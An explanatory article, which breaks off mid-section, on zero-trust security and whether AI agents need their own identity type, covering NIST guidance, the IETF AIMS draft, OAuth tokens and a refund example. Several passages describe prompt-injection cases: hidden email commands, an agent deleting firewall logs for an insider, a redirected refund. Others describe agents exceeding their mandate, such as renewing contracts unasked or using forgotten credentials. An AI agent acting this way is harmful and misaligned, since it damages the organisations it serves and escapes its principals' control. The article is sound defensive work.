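# AI agents under zero trust: ordinary identities or a distinct identity type

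## Zero trust, identity types and the question in dispute

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that grants no access by default. Each request for a file, database or application must pass a check of who or what is making it, the circumstances and the relevant policy. Requests from inside the company's own network are checked as strictly as those from outside. Most organisations designed these checks for employees and their laptops. They now also have to give access to AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and calls tools to complete a task, such as reading a mailbox, querying a sales database and filing a report. Security buyers, vendors and standards bodies disagree about what kind of identity an agent should have. The ordinary-identity camp holds that existing kinds cover agents too if zero-trust rules are properly applied, while the distinct-type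 camp holds that agents need their own kind of identity, with adapted rules.

### How a zero-trust system handles a request

Zero trust replaced a model that relied on a guarded perimeter. A firewall kept outsiders out, but anyone logged in behind it could reach a broad range of systems, so an intruder who got through could move easily from machine to machine. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the case against trusting a request because of its network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. The standard reference is Rose, Borchert and colleagues' *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-207. Its definition centres on "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" in a network that the defender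 assumes an attacker has already entered. Least privilege means granting only the access a job needs.

Rose and colleagues compare the remaining trust in any system to that in an airport terminal, where passengers, staff and crew move about and all count as screened once they have passed the security checkpoint. Zero trust tries to make the terminal as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each gate.

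In zero trust terminology, the party asking for access is the subject and the thing it wants is the resource. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by issuing any session credential and configuring the enforcement point. The 2020 text already counts "applications and other non-human entities that request information from resources" as subjects.

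Suppose an employee opens the human-resources database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop picks up the request. (Rose and colleagues call this program a "device agent"; it has nothing to do with AI.) The program forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine then runs a trust algorithm over five kinds of input:

- the request itself, including the software and operating-system version behind it;
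- the subject's record, with its attributes and privileges;
- the laptop's observed condition, compared with what the organisation's inventory says it should be;
- the minimum requirements for this database, such as a second login factor or a ban on foreign network addresses;
- threat intelligence about current attacks.

The organisation or a vendor's proprietary formula may set the weight of each input. An employee with the right role but an unpatched laptop may get restricted access or none. If the request is approved, the administrator sets up a channel for encrypted traffic between the laptop's program and a gateway in front of the database. To do this, it may send them an address, a port number and a session key. The administrator closes the channel when the work ends, the session times out or the employee fails to reauthenticate.

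Rose and colleagues derive this sequence from seven tenets, of which four matter most for agents. Access is granted per session, with the least privilege the task requires, and permission for one resource does not carry over to another. Policy is dynamic, so it can take account of the time of day or a subject's past behaviour. No device or program is trusted merely because the organisation owns it. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) continue throughout the session. Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and accept that an organisation may not implement all of them in pure form. They also leave some latitude in how often access is checked. Their definition refers to decisions per request, while the tenet refers to access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference is small for an employee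 who clicks a few dozen times an hour, but larger for an agent that can make thousands of calls in that time.

### The kinds of identity already in use

The policy engine can apply rules about a subject only if a record describes it. In security engineering, a principal is any entity that a system can authenticate and give permissions to. An identity type is a class of principal in a directory or policy system, with its own attributes, lifecycle and rules. Before organisations had AI agents, most of their principals belonged to one of four types.

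| Identity type | What it presents as proof | Where its permissions come from | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Password, one-time code or certificate, often in combination | Role, job code, individual grants | Human resources records a departure and IT disables the account |
| Device | Certificate on the machine, plus checks of its software and patches | Inventory entry, ownership, current condition | IT revokes the certificate and strikes the machine from the inventory |
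| Service account | Password or key, often unchanged for long periods | Standing grants from an administrator | Somebody has to notice that it is no longer needed |
| Workload | Short-lived cryptographic credential | Policy attached to the workload's identifier | The credential expires and the issuer does not renew it |

A person's identity is established outside the computer system, before they have an account. In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article presented by the network-equipment company Cisco, Cisco's Matt Caulfield says that a new employee first goes through a background check, an interview and identity verification. After that, much of the account's lifecycle can run automatically. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, describes one standard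 for this, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which is used to create, update and remove accounts across many applications. The standard does not authenticate users or set their permissions.

Devices have their own identities because a valid password proves nothing about the machine it was typed on. Rose and colleagues state that a subject's credentials alone are not enough to authenticate a device, and describe an approved subject as a combination of user, application and device. A single request could therefore carry several types of identity before anyone proposed a distinct type for agents.

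Service accounts and workload identities both belong to software and, along with keys and bots, are usually called non-human identities. A service account's key shows only that the caller has the key, while a workload credential shows something about the program itself. Under SPIFFE, an open framework for workload identity, an issuing service gathers evidence about the running software, such as which machine it is on and how it was launched, before giving it a short-lived certificate or signed token. The software must keep renewing this credential, so an abandoned workload loses its access even if everyone has forgotten about it.

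Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, writes that many organisations already struggle to remove abandoned service accounts and that attackers exploit those that remain. According to Davé (2025), in *What Kind of Identity Should Your AI Agent Have?*, most organisations have no system for managing what workloads may access and have only "a secrets database". Dern wrote for Oasis Security and Davé for Aembit, both of which sell solutions to these problems. NIST does not, and its blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on public comments about the concept paper, also traces many substantial security incidents to lost or misused long-lived tokens.

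### What an agent adds to the request

In the loop Booth and colleagues describe, an agent takes in instructions, uses them to fetch context from other resources, processes the results, perhaps takes an action, and returns a response. The loop may repeat several times, each time giving the language model new data or tools. Their project excludes language models that work only from their training data and systems that only retrieve documents to improve an answer. Dern borrows a distinction from the AI company Anthropic between workflows, in which programmers fix the path through the code and call the model at set points, and agents, in which the model picks the next step. Both can use the same tools with the same permissions. Some agents can also start sub-agents for parts of a job, as noted in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate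 wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

An agent typically reaches other services by presenting an access token, a credential that identifies the caller and specifies what it may do. OAuth 2.0, the main standard for issuing such tokens, lets a person allow an application to read their calendar, for example, without giving it their password. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's post points out that a bearer token or a fixed key does not prove identity. It recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties the token to a cryptographic key that the caller must also control, so a stolen token is unusable without the key.

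Delegation means that a person or system gives an agent limited authority to act for it, with both parties still identifiable. If an employee delegates the reading of a customer database to an agent, the database's log can show the employee's authority and the agent's action. Under impersonation, the agent signs in with the employee's own credentials or runs inside the employee's account, and the log shows only the employee. HashiCorp's *Agentic AI changes the shape of trust* illustrates the problem with a user who asks an agent to pull customer data, compare it with a finance system and write a report. Three months later, an investigator asks which agent did that and under whose authority. Nobody can answer, because the access looked like ordinary user activity. HashiCorp sells tools for managing credentials.

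Writers do not use these terms consistently. HashiCorp uses "delegated access" for agents that inherit a user's identity. Under the stricter definition, this would be impersonation unless the agent also remains visible. HashiCorp contrasts it with autonomous access, where an agent signs in with its own identity and acts outside any single user's authority. A scheduling assistant would normally have delegated access, while a program that repairs servers overnight would normally have autonomous access. An agent can also switch between the two.

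Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of a phishing email with hidden commands that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In another of its hypothetical cases, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, although the insider had no right to do so. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. A check that confirmed only that the agent's credentials were genuine and its actions were within its permissions would let the deletion through.

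### Three questions that pass for one

The dispute looks like a single disagreement over whether agents are special. DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026), in *NIST and AI agents*, writing for the password-manager company 1Password, call agent identity "not a single problem", and much of the apparent conflict does come from people answering different questions. Three of them need separating:

- Do zero-trust principles apply to agents?
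- Should each agent have its own identity record?
- Does that record need a new type, with its own rules?

Outright rejection of zero-trust principles for AI agents is hard to find. Booth and colleagues ask how, rather than whether, the principles can apply to agent authorisation. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to align their agent controls with common zero-trust principles and with NIST's architecture. HashiCorp writes that "the principles still apply" but that the surface and the speed change. Articles with more critical headlines also keep the framework. Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* (2026), sponsored by the access-management vendor Teleport, calls for new rules within zero trust. Lasky (2026), in *Executive Q&A*, interviews John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT on why zero trust must evolve. A session description from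 the research firm Gartner is more reserved. It accepts that zero trust for agents requires an established identity but calls the remaining principles, such as least privilege, "vague", which is a criticism of missing detail rather than a rejection of the principles.

Support for giving each agent its own record is nearly as broad. The Australian Signals Directorate wants developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal" with unique keys or certificates. In its post, NIST asks organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities" whose identifiers, credentials and entitlements remain bound to the user or system that operates them. HashiCorp wants every agent to have a verifiable identity instead of a shared key or a borrowed role, and Cisco argues the same in VentureBeat. Both vendors sell related products, so the government documents are better evidence of agreement.

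Although the guidance agrees, people commonly give agents their own passwords or run them inside their own accounts because it is quick, according to NIST's post. Davé also makes an exception, advising a human identity when an agent acts specifically for one individual and a non-human identity when it works by itself across many tasks. The meaning of "each agent" is also unsettled. Booth and colleagues ask whether the data describing an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. An organisation that counts every sub-agent will keep far more records than one that counts each deployed product once.

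The disagreement is over whether agents need a distinct identity type. An organisation can give an agent its own record by adding an entry to its list of workloads or service accounts. This makes the agent separately identifiable without creating a new type. A new type would be a class of record with its own rules, for example that each record must name the responsible employee and expire when the assignment ends, and that no agent in the class may extend its own permissions. Tagging a workload record "agent" would create a new type only if different rules applied to tagged records.

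Some official phrases leave open whether agents are a distinct identity type. "Distinct principal" requires that one agent be distinguishable from other principals, not that agents form a separate class. The same Australian guidance tells organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks and not as a standalone discipline. "First-class entities" also leaves the question open, since NIST's post goes on to recommend existing standards as the foundation. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, says most plainly that agents need their own identities, controls and accountability, and that security teams can get there by reframing what they already know.

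Others take a position on the identity type. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a workload in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Davé suggests that agents fit neither the human nor the non-human category and proposes a combined "agentic identity". Both accept that agents need identities that a system can check and work with OAuth and similar standards.

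### Two meanings of "ordinary"

Those who favour ordinary identities for agents disagree about which existing type to model them on. Some would treat an agent like an employee, and others would treat it like a workload or a privileged machine account, which is a software account with powerful permissions and correspondingly tight controls.

The best-known statement of the employee version comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In a keynote at the CES trade show in January 2025, he described agents as a digital workforce and said that companies would "onboard them just like you onboard an employee" (quoted by Dern). Morse (2025), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang says that IT will 'become the HR of AI agents'*, reported his related prediction that IT departments would become "the HR department of AI agents". By Morse's account, onboarding meant teaching an agent the company's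 vocabulary, showing it examples of the expected work, briefing it on company policies and keeping it in line. Most of that is training and supervision. Huang was not specifying how a directory should store an agent's record, and his remark would be a poor technical proposal if read as one.

Security writers nonetheless treated it as an identity question. Dern asks whether companies should manage agents like employees, centrally and with defined roles and job codes in a human-resources database, or as workloads with non-human identities, and rejects the employee model. The comparison with employees has persisted. Ma (2025) reported in October that Huang expected AI to go through hiring and orientation to absorb a company's culture. A year later Caulfield told VentureBeat that agents lack any equivalent of human onboarding: "We hire people over weeks or months. We hire agents in minutes."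 This comparison identifies a gap but does not imply that the employee process would suit agents.

The two versions lead to different records for the same agent. Under the employee version, an agent that matches supplier invoices to purchase orders gets a username in the staff directory, a manager, a finance role and perhaps a place in the quarterly access review. It keeps its access until someone processes its departure. Davé describes this option as giving the agent a record in Okta, a widely used staff-login service, "so it can operate like any other employee". Under the workload version, the agent receives an identifier and a short-lived credential when it starts, instead of a username. It calls the invoice and purchasing systems directly, can use only the functions that policy allows for that identifier, and loses access when the credential expires. If it can also release payments, administrators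 might manage it as a privileged machine account, with a named owner, closer logging and a separate approval for large sums.

Neither version requires a new identity type, and a defender of either can call agents ordinary. But an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the other. Software cannot attend an interview or answer a login prompt on its own phone. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to copy the employee process in full, but not for anyone who treats agents as workloads, which have never done either.

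## The case for treating agents as ordinary identities

Kasselman and colleagues make the most detailed argument for ordinary identities in their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which treats agents as workloads. They define an agent as a workload that goes back and forth between a language model and a set of tools, services and resources until the model or the program's own logic ends the job. Under this definition, the agent is the program around the model, and the model is another outside service that the program must log in to.

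An agent needs a name, a way to prove the name is its own, permission to use resources, and a record of what it did. Standards already exist for all of these, so the draft explains how to combine them and adds no new protocol. "We don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap," writes Lombardo in *Assembly Required*. Lombardo co-wrote the draft and works for AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

Lombardo describes several ways in which agents differ from other software, but he classes them all as differences in risk, and the draft addresses them by applying existing mechanisms more strictly. An agent decides which tools to call while it is running, so nobody can list its actions at deployment. A single task often crosses several organisations, and many agents exist for only seconds or minutes. Lombardo also compares an agent with poorly secured credentials to a privileged insider who leaves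 no audit trail.

### The layers of an agent identity system

Kasselman and colleagues' model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), is a list of functions arranged in layers, with the higher layers depending on the lower ones. A company can buy these functions as one product or spread them over several products it already owns.

The bottom layer is the identifier, and every agent gets exactly one, in a format from the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The identifier looks like a web address and is unique within a trust domain, roughly the set of systems that rely on the same issuer. It stays the same for as long as the workload identity exists, because permissions and logs refer to it. SPIFFE identifiers already fit this format.

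Anyone can copy a name, so the next layer is a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key the agent controls. The credential can be a certificate or a signed token, and it must expire and should be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys, the fixed strings many programs use to access a service, an "antipattern" for agents, partly because the keys are hard to replace. If an older system accepts only its own type of credential, the agent may exchange its main credential for one of that type.

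Provisioning follows SPIFFE's pattern, in which the issuer checks the running software before it grants a credential and again at each renewal. The evidence may include hardware measurements, the origin of the code or its configuration. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier the credential contains and how long it lasts. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal them.

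An agent and the service it calls can authenticate each other with mutual TLS, in which each presents a certificate when they open an encrypted connection. Company networks often contain proxies and gateways that end one connection and start another, so the service behind them no longer receives the agent's certificate. In that case, the agent can sign each request so that proof of its identity travels with the message. Because an attacker might copy a signed message and send it again, recipients also check its expiry time, its intended destination and a unique number.

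The authorisation layer uses OAuth, and the monitoring layer sits above it. At a minimum, the logs must record the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and any risk assessment that influenced the decision. Services can also subscribe to security alerts. If a service receives an alert that the company has disabled an employee's account, it must stop accepting the permissions it had stored for that employee's agents.

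Kasselman and colleagues describe policy and compliance in much less detail. They define policy as the combined configuration of the other layers and compliance as comparing the logs with that policy. They leave the content of both to each organisation.

### One refund, two tokens

Suppose an online shop runs an agent for its customer-service staff, and an employee asks it to refund €84 to a customer for order 5521. The steps in this example follow the draft.

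When the shop's platform starts the agent, the issuer checks the machine and the software, then gives the agent the identifier `spiffe://shop.example/support/refund-agent` and a credential that lasts an hour. The employee signs in to the company's authorisation server in a browser, preferably with a passkey, and approves the agent's access to refunds. The server sends the agent a one-time code through the browser. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, using its credential to prove which program it is.

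The agent presents this token to the payments service. The `client_id` field identifies the agent, and the `sub` (subject) field identifies the employee. Kasselman and colleagues require the service to take both into account. It can refuse a refund if either the employee or the agent isn't allowed to issue one. Its log will contain both names, so the investigator in HashiCorp's example would have found an answer there.

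Within the payments service, one program checks the order, another applies fraud rules and a third instructs the card processor. If they all passed the access token along, a thief who found a copy in a log file could use it to start another refund. The service therefore exchanges the access token for a transaction token that covers only this refund.

| | Access token | Transaction token |
|---|---|---|
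| Who is involved | `client_id`: `spiffe://shop.example/support/refund-agent`; `sub`: `employee-2087` | Identity details carried over from the access token |
| What it covers | Creating refunds | Refunding €84 for order 5521, under a unique transaction number |
| Who accepts it | The payments service, at its entry point | The programs inside the payments service |
| How long it lasts | Ten minutes | One minute |
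| What a thief could do with it | Request other refunds until it expires, unless it is tied to a key | Nothing beyond this refund, and not for a different amount |

The transaction token is created only after the agent has made its request. It limits the damage from theft inside the payments service, but it does not stop the agent from requesting the wrong refund. The agent still holds an access token that allows any number of refunds until it expires.

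Asking the employee to confirm would help, and OpenID, a family of standards built on OAuth, already has a method for sending an approval request to someone's phone. But that method is designed for programs that can determine in advance when to ask, and here the need may arise in the middle of the job, when the payments service receives the amount. Lombardo describes a follow-on draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, in which the payments service starts the approval process by replying to the agent's request with a signed description of the operation. The agent passes this on for approval, and the authorisation server then issues an access token for that transaction alone. Kasselman and colleagues require the final decision to come from the authorisation server, so an "Approve" button in the agent's own window would not be enough.

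Some agents do not act for an employee. An agent that processes returned goods overnight would request a token for itself, using its credential instead of a stored password, as ordinary server software does today.

### What adoption by the IETF means

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues announced the first version on 2 March 2026. Its four authors came from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Nick Steele of OpenAI joined for the second version that month, and Aaron Parecki of Okta had joined by the third, dated 1 June.

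The draft needed an IETF group to take it on, and WIMSE discussed it at an online meeting on 3 June. According to the minutes, the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Pieter Kasselman argued that "AI is software" and that nobody was starting from scratch. Most speakers were in favour. Yaron Sheffer, who works on other WIMSE documents, supported the project but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". In the meeting's chat (2026), co-author Brian Campbell wrote that the work should not define new things but could show where new work was needed.

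WIMSE had adopted the draft by 9 September, and its successor is called *draft-ietf-wimse-aims*, according to the IETF's status page. Adoption gives the draft a standing that most proposals lack, since anyone may submit a draft to the IETF and an individual draft has no formal status. Ni and Liu (2026), for example, submitted a separate one on using WIMSE for AI agents. Once a working group adopts a draft, the whole group is responsible for the text. At the June meeting Justin Richer, one of the two chairs, described adoption as accepting the draft as a "starting point". The other chair, Kasselman, is the draft's lead author, although Richer announced the call for adoption.

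Adoption neither makes the draft a standard nor commits the IETF to the view that every agent is a workload. The July version was intended as an "Informational" document, a category outside the standards track. Sheffer objected that it was still full of the capitalised MUSTs and SHOULDs of a binding specification, and asked the authors to choose one or the other.

The draft also has competitors. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, compares AIMS with two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth.

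### Five old mistakes

In NIST's *Back to the Future* post, published on 27 August 2026, the agency's Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo go through five habits in how companies deploy agents. They argue that security teams have been fighting the same habits for decades.

The first is credential sharing, which is especially serious for payments and health records. Inside a company, SPIFFE and OAuth can give the agent the separate identity that Fisher and Galluzzo want. They are less confident about consumers' agents. A shop has no control over a customer's personal agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO standards body is looking at ways to tie an agent's login to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

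The second habit is using static keys. A long-lived key is often the quickest way to get a trial running, and developers leave such keys in configuration files, notes and logs. The key may stay valid indefinitely even if the agent exists for only a few minutes. Companies can already replace these keys with tokens that expire quickly, work only at one named service and allow only a narrow set of actions. Fisher and Galluzzo expect the underlying standards to need further development but see no reason to wait.

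Moving to modern protocols doesn't end their third habit, broad access, because a company can issue an OAuth token with permissions as broad as those of the key it replaced. Agents make broad access more dangerous because they work quickly, try several routes to a goal and may delete a whole dataset along the way. Even an agent with tight permissions may find and use a forgotten credential. The post recommends Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions. With it, the shop's agent could request permission to refund one order up to a stated amount, whereas an ordinary token might cover refunds in general. Fisher and Galluzzo admit that granting access only when it is needed is still far from universal, even though zero-trust projects have become common.

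The fourth habit is running an agent on a laptop inside the user's own account, where it effectively impersonates the user. For this case, the post proposes containing the agent in a sandbox or a hardened harness, the software around the model that controls what it can run. These measures limit the agent but do not identify it. Fisher and Galluzzo also note that specialists have not yet agreed on how to deploy such agents.

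The last problem is overuse of human approval. Attackers have long broken into accounts by flooding a victim's phone with login approval requests until the victim taps "allow". An agent that keeps asking for permission trains its user to do the same. The agent may also ask for a password, which brings back the first problem. One possible remedy is a "flight plan" that the user approves before the agent starts, though Fisher and Galluzzo concede that there may be no standards for this.

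The claim that these are old failures with known remedies is therefore strongest for shared passwords and static keys inside a company. Local accounts and approval fatigue are also old failures, but much of the remedy for them is still being developed. The post gives no figures on how well the remedies work with agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, agrees that little of the IETF's discussion was new, but calls the old problems "less adequately resolved" and says AI brings them back at greater speed and scale.

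### The cost of a separate system

Kasselman and colleagues also warn that groups working in isolation will build incompatible systems and pay to repeat work that others have already done. Lombardo complains that each new proposal for agent identity seemed to start from scratch, right down to the token format.

In the shop example, the payments service already checks certificates and tokens from dozens of other programs. If agents used a separate kind of credential, the shop would need a second set of checks, a second way to withdraw access and a second log format. Attackers could look for differences between the two systems. An agent that handed part of its job to an ordinary program would cross from one system to the other mid-task.

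These drawbacks depend on how separate the new system is. A company could add a new type of directory record for agents and keep using SPIFFE credentials and OAuth tokens. The argument is therefore strong against a new protocol but weak against a new record type.

The case also comes from interested parties. AWS, Okta, Ping Identity and Zscaler sell identity or access products, and they benefit if customers can extend what they already own. Vendors of new products for agents have the opposite incentive. Lombardo's best independent support is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs log in to their platforms with short-lived workload credentials instead of static keys. Lombardo calls this the AIMS model "landing in real systems". This shows that the lower layers of AIMS work commercially, but these platforms are checking programs requesting access to an AI model or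 a database, not deciding what an agent may do for an employee.

### Agents that do not look like workloads

Some participants in the group that adopted the draft questioned its central definition. At WIMSE's meeting in Vienna in July, one asked whether the draft could separate "agent" from "workload", and another withheld support because it mixed up the two, according to the IETF's minutes. A third said, "I don't believe all Agents are workload," and asked whether a program that has only a client name and a secret should count as one. Richer had raised a similar concern in June, saying that one of the hardest parts would be to make clear which agents the model suits.

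Sheffer's review of the draft, which Songbo Bu (2026) reproduces in a reply on the WIMSE mailing list, gives the clearest example of where workload identity fits badly. It suits a company that writes, runs and inspects its own software, but a company that rents an agent from a vendor may be unable to inspect it, give it a credential or decide when its identity ends. If the shop's refund agent ran on a supplier's servers, the shop could not carry out the check at the start of the example.

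*Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), an individual draft whose authors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff, addresses part of this problem. The platform that hosts an agent signs a statement identifying it, and the agent presents the statement to another company's authorisation server. That server's administrators decide once whether to trust the platform, instead of registering each agent, and their own policy still determines what the agent may do. The method keeps the agent within the workload model, but the shop now has to trust the supplier to report correctly which software is running. It also covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it would not be enough for the employee's refund.

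Sub-agents pose a different problem. Karthik Rampalli told the Vienna meeting that a sub-agent often uses the credentials of the agent that started it, so the receiving service can identify only the parent. Two participants doubted that this was a gap in the standards, because a credential tied to a key is hard to share and OAuth already has ways to prevent sharing. Their defence is fair, but it depends on developers giving each sub-agent its own key.

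Sheffer also found that the draft covered issuing and renewing credentials but not retiring an agent. Ending renewal would cut off the agent's access, but investigators might still need to know years later what an identifier had referred to. The draft did not specify who should keep that information or for how long, and the July version still listed only initial issuance and renewal. The group can fix this omission without a new identity type. Rules on how long to keep an identifier would be useful for any workload.

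### Who turns a task into permissions?

A more serious gap lies between what the employee asks for and what the token permits. The employee might give the agent only a broad task, which Kasselman and colleagues call a mission, such as "Sort out this customer's complaint." Before the agent can request a token, something has to turn that sentence into specific actions, such as reading order 5521 and creating one refund of up to €84. Kasselman and colleagues assume that a planning step does this and leave the method outside the scope of their draft.

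The gap hardly matters for conventional software, because a developer knows in advance which services the program will call. The access an agent needs depends on the task and on what the agent finds while doing it. If the language model does the planning, hidden text in the customer's complaint could lead it to request far more access than the job requires. The authorisation server can refuse such a request only if its policy defines what access is reasonable.

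Policy is out of scope as well. Kasselman and colleagues argue that it depends too much on each company's risks, regulators and internal rules to be worth standardising in their framework. Sheffer replied that what matters is whether companies need to understand one another's policies, not whether those policies vary, and that a chain of agents crossing several organisations may require them to. The July version kept the exclusion.

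The draft explains in detail how to carry a permission safely from one system to another but gives little guidance on how to choose it, which is where agents differ most from other workloads. This weakens Lombardo's claim to practitioners that companies already have most of what they need. It gives less support to the case for a distinct identity type, because a new type would not translate the employee's instruction into permissions either.

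### Limiting reach and limiting use

One commenter on NIST's post objected to the whole approach, arguing that agents are probabilistic and that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another pointed out that an agent could drift from what its user intended even when every identity was known and every authorisation was valid.

This objection applies to the refund agent. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions for the agent to refund a different order. As with the patching agent that deleted firewall logs, the credential is genuine and the permission covers the action, so the payments service would accept the request. The transaction token would then protect the wrong refund on its way to the card processor.

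Defenders of treating agents as ordinary identities can argue that a human clerk with the right to issue refunds may misuse it, just as an agent may, and that no directory entry prevents this. Companies rely on spending limits, second signatures and audits, and can apply the same controls to agents. The comparison is weaker when a company runs many copies of one agent, because they may all obey the same hidden instruction, whereas a company can expect its clerks to make different mistakes.

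In a more technical reply, Bu supports Sheffer's request that the language model have no access to credentials. Bu would treat the model's output as untrusted. A separate component would hold the keys and receive only narrowly defined requests, which it could reject under its own rules. An injected instruction might then alter the model's output without gaining control of the part of the agent that can act. In the shop, that component could compare the order number in each refund request with the case the employee had opened, and block the refund for the other order. The draft's July version bans giving credentials to the model, as Sheffer asked, but does not require a component like the one Bu describes.

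The more exactly a permission describes the task, the fewer ways there are to misuse it, so part of the problem of use becomes a problem of reach again. Engineers are still working out how exact a permission can be. In early September, participants in a long thread on the IETF's mailing lists (2026) discussed how to tie an OAuth-approved call to the specific values that an agent passes to a tool. Even a perfect match between the two would not prevent some errors. If the agent wrongly concludes that the customer deserves a refund, and the employee has opened the right case, a refund of €84 for order 5521 will pass every check.

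## The case for a distinct identity type

A refund issued by an agent can pass every check and still be wrong, because permissions describe what the agent may do, not the job someone gave it. OpenAI's guide for security chiefs, *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), uses an agent that processes supplier invoices to illustrate the same problem.

While working, the agent discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within its permissions, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would respond. The employee recognises a new commitment and takes it to someone authorised to approve it. The program stops because the renewal falls outside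 its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and try to pay.

A program's code limits what it does with a broad permission, and an employee's judgement often does the same. Both sometimes fail, as when an employee renews a subscription without asking or a badly written script pays a bill it shouldn't. But an agent has no fixed code path and its judgement is less dependable, so controlling it depends more on the permission itself. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval before any new commitment.

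Neither measure requires a new identity type. The payment system could require a manager's approval for every new contract, whether the request came from an agent, a script or a trainee. Evidence that agents are risky therefore supports tighter rules. A case for a new type has to show that agents' records need information or rules that are unnecessary for other software. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, claims that agents differ from service accounts in structure, not only in speed or number. It says that their behaviour arises at run time, that they determine what access they need with each call, and that they work through chains of delegation. Other writers add that the text an agent reads can steer it.

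### Needs that nobody can list in advance

Least privilege assumes that someone knows what access a job requires. When an agent chooses its steps as it goes, whoever sets its permissions has to guess. Booth and colleagues leave open how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask what should happen when an agent gains a new tool. An agent may also combine data from two systems into something more sensitive, which the user may have no right to see.

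*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation paper with Tobin South as lead editor and support from WorkOS, describes the resulting dilemma. A company that approves everything an agent might need gives up least privilege. If it approves each step instead, its staff will face thousands of requests and approval fatigue. In one of the paper's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget around to get more clicks, and within seconds the agent makes hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. Agents also receive vaguer instructions than ordinary software does. Pressing a "pay" button leaves a clear record of what the user wanted, but an agent that is forwarded a long email thread with a one-line request has to work out how much authority the user meant to give.

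Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) explains why broad access matters more for an agent than for a script: "A service account is safe partly because the code calling it is fixed." An auditor can read a program's code to confirm that it never deletes customer records, even if its credential would allow it, but can't check an agent's future choices this way. Auth0, an identity vendor, therefore recommends defining permissions in business terms, such as issuing refunds under $50, instead of granting a general right to change billing records.

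Even narrow permissions can be harmful in combination. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that a series of individually authorised steps may produce an outcome that no one approved. For example, an agent that may read salary records and post to a company-wide channel could reveal salaries to the whole company, even though each permission is defensible on its own. In Help Net Security, Chris Webber of Teleport extends the point to groups of agents and wants limits on what a swarm can do together.

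The obvious reply is that people are unpredictable too, and companies give employees a role, a budget and a manager instead of listing their actions in advance. ZITADEL's *AI Agent Identity*, by the founder of another identity vendor, argues more precisely that a company can specify an agent's tools, resources and maximum authority, and require approval for rare high-impact actions, even though nobody can specify the sequence of steps it will take. Arcade's *Why Agents Don't Need Non-Human Identity* argues that agents are simply applications, and that ordinary applications such as Spotify already behave unpredictably. This comparison is weaker because a music recommender's unpredictability affects which song plays next, not which company systems it contacts.

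ZITADEL's reply shows that an agent can have a meaningful limit without a complete list of its actions. Such a limit does not make agents as safe as employees with the same access, and ZITADEL doesn't claim it does. Excessive access used to be a dormant risk until someone stole a credential, but an agent may use all of it in its ordinary work. Still, the two sides recommend much the same remedy, a permission that covers one task and expires when the task ends.

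That remedy suits other software as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends it for every non-human identity, along with regular reviews and credentials that expire within minutes. The paper notes that developers have long created service accounts with standing permissions that nobody reviews. An agent's unpredictability makes the remedy more urgent but is no reason to reserve it for a new identity type.

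### One agent, two sources of authority

An agent may sort a support queue overnight under its own permissions, then answer a customer in the morning under an employee's. South calls such agents hybrid. Aembit, Davé's company, concludes that agents are "a new identity class" that shares properties with both workloads and people but is identical to neither.

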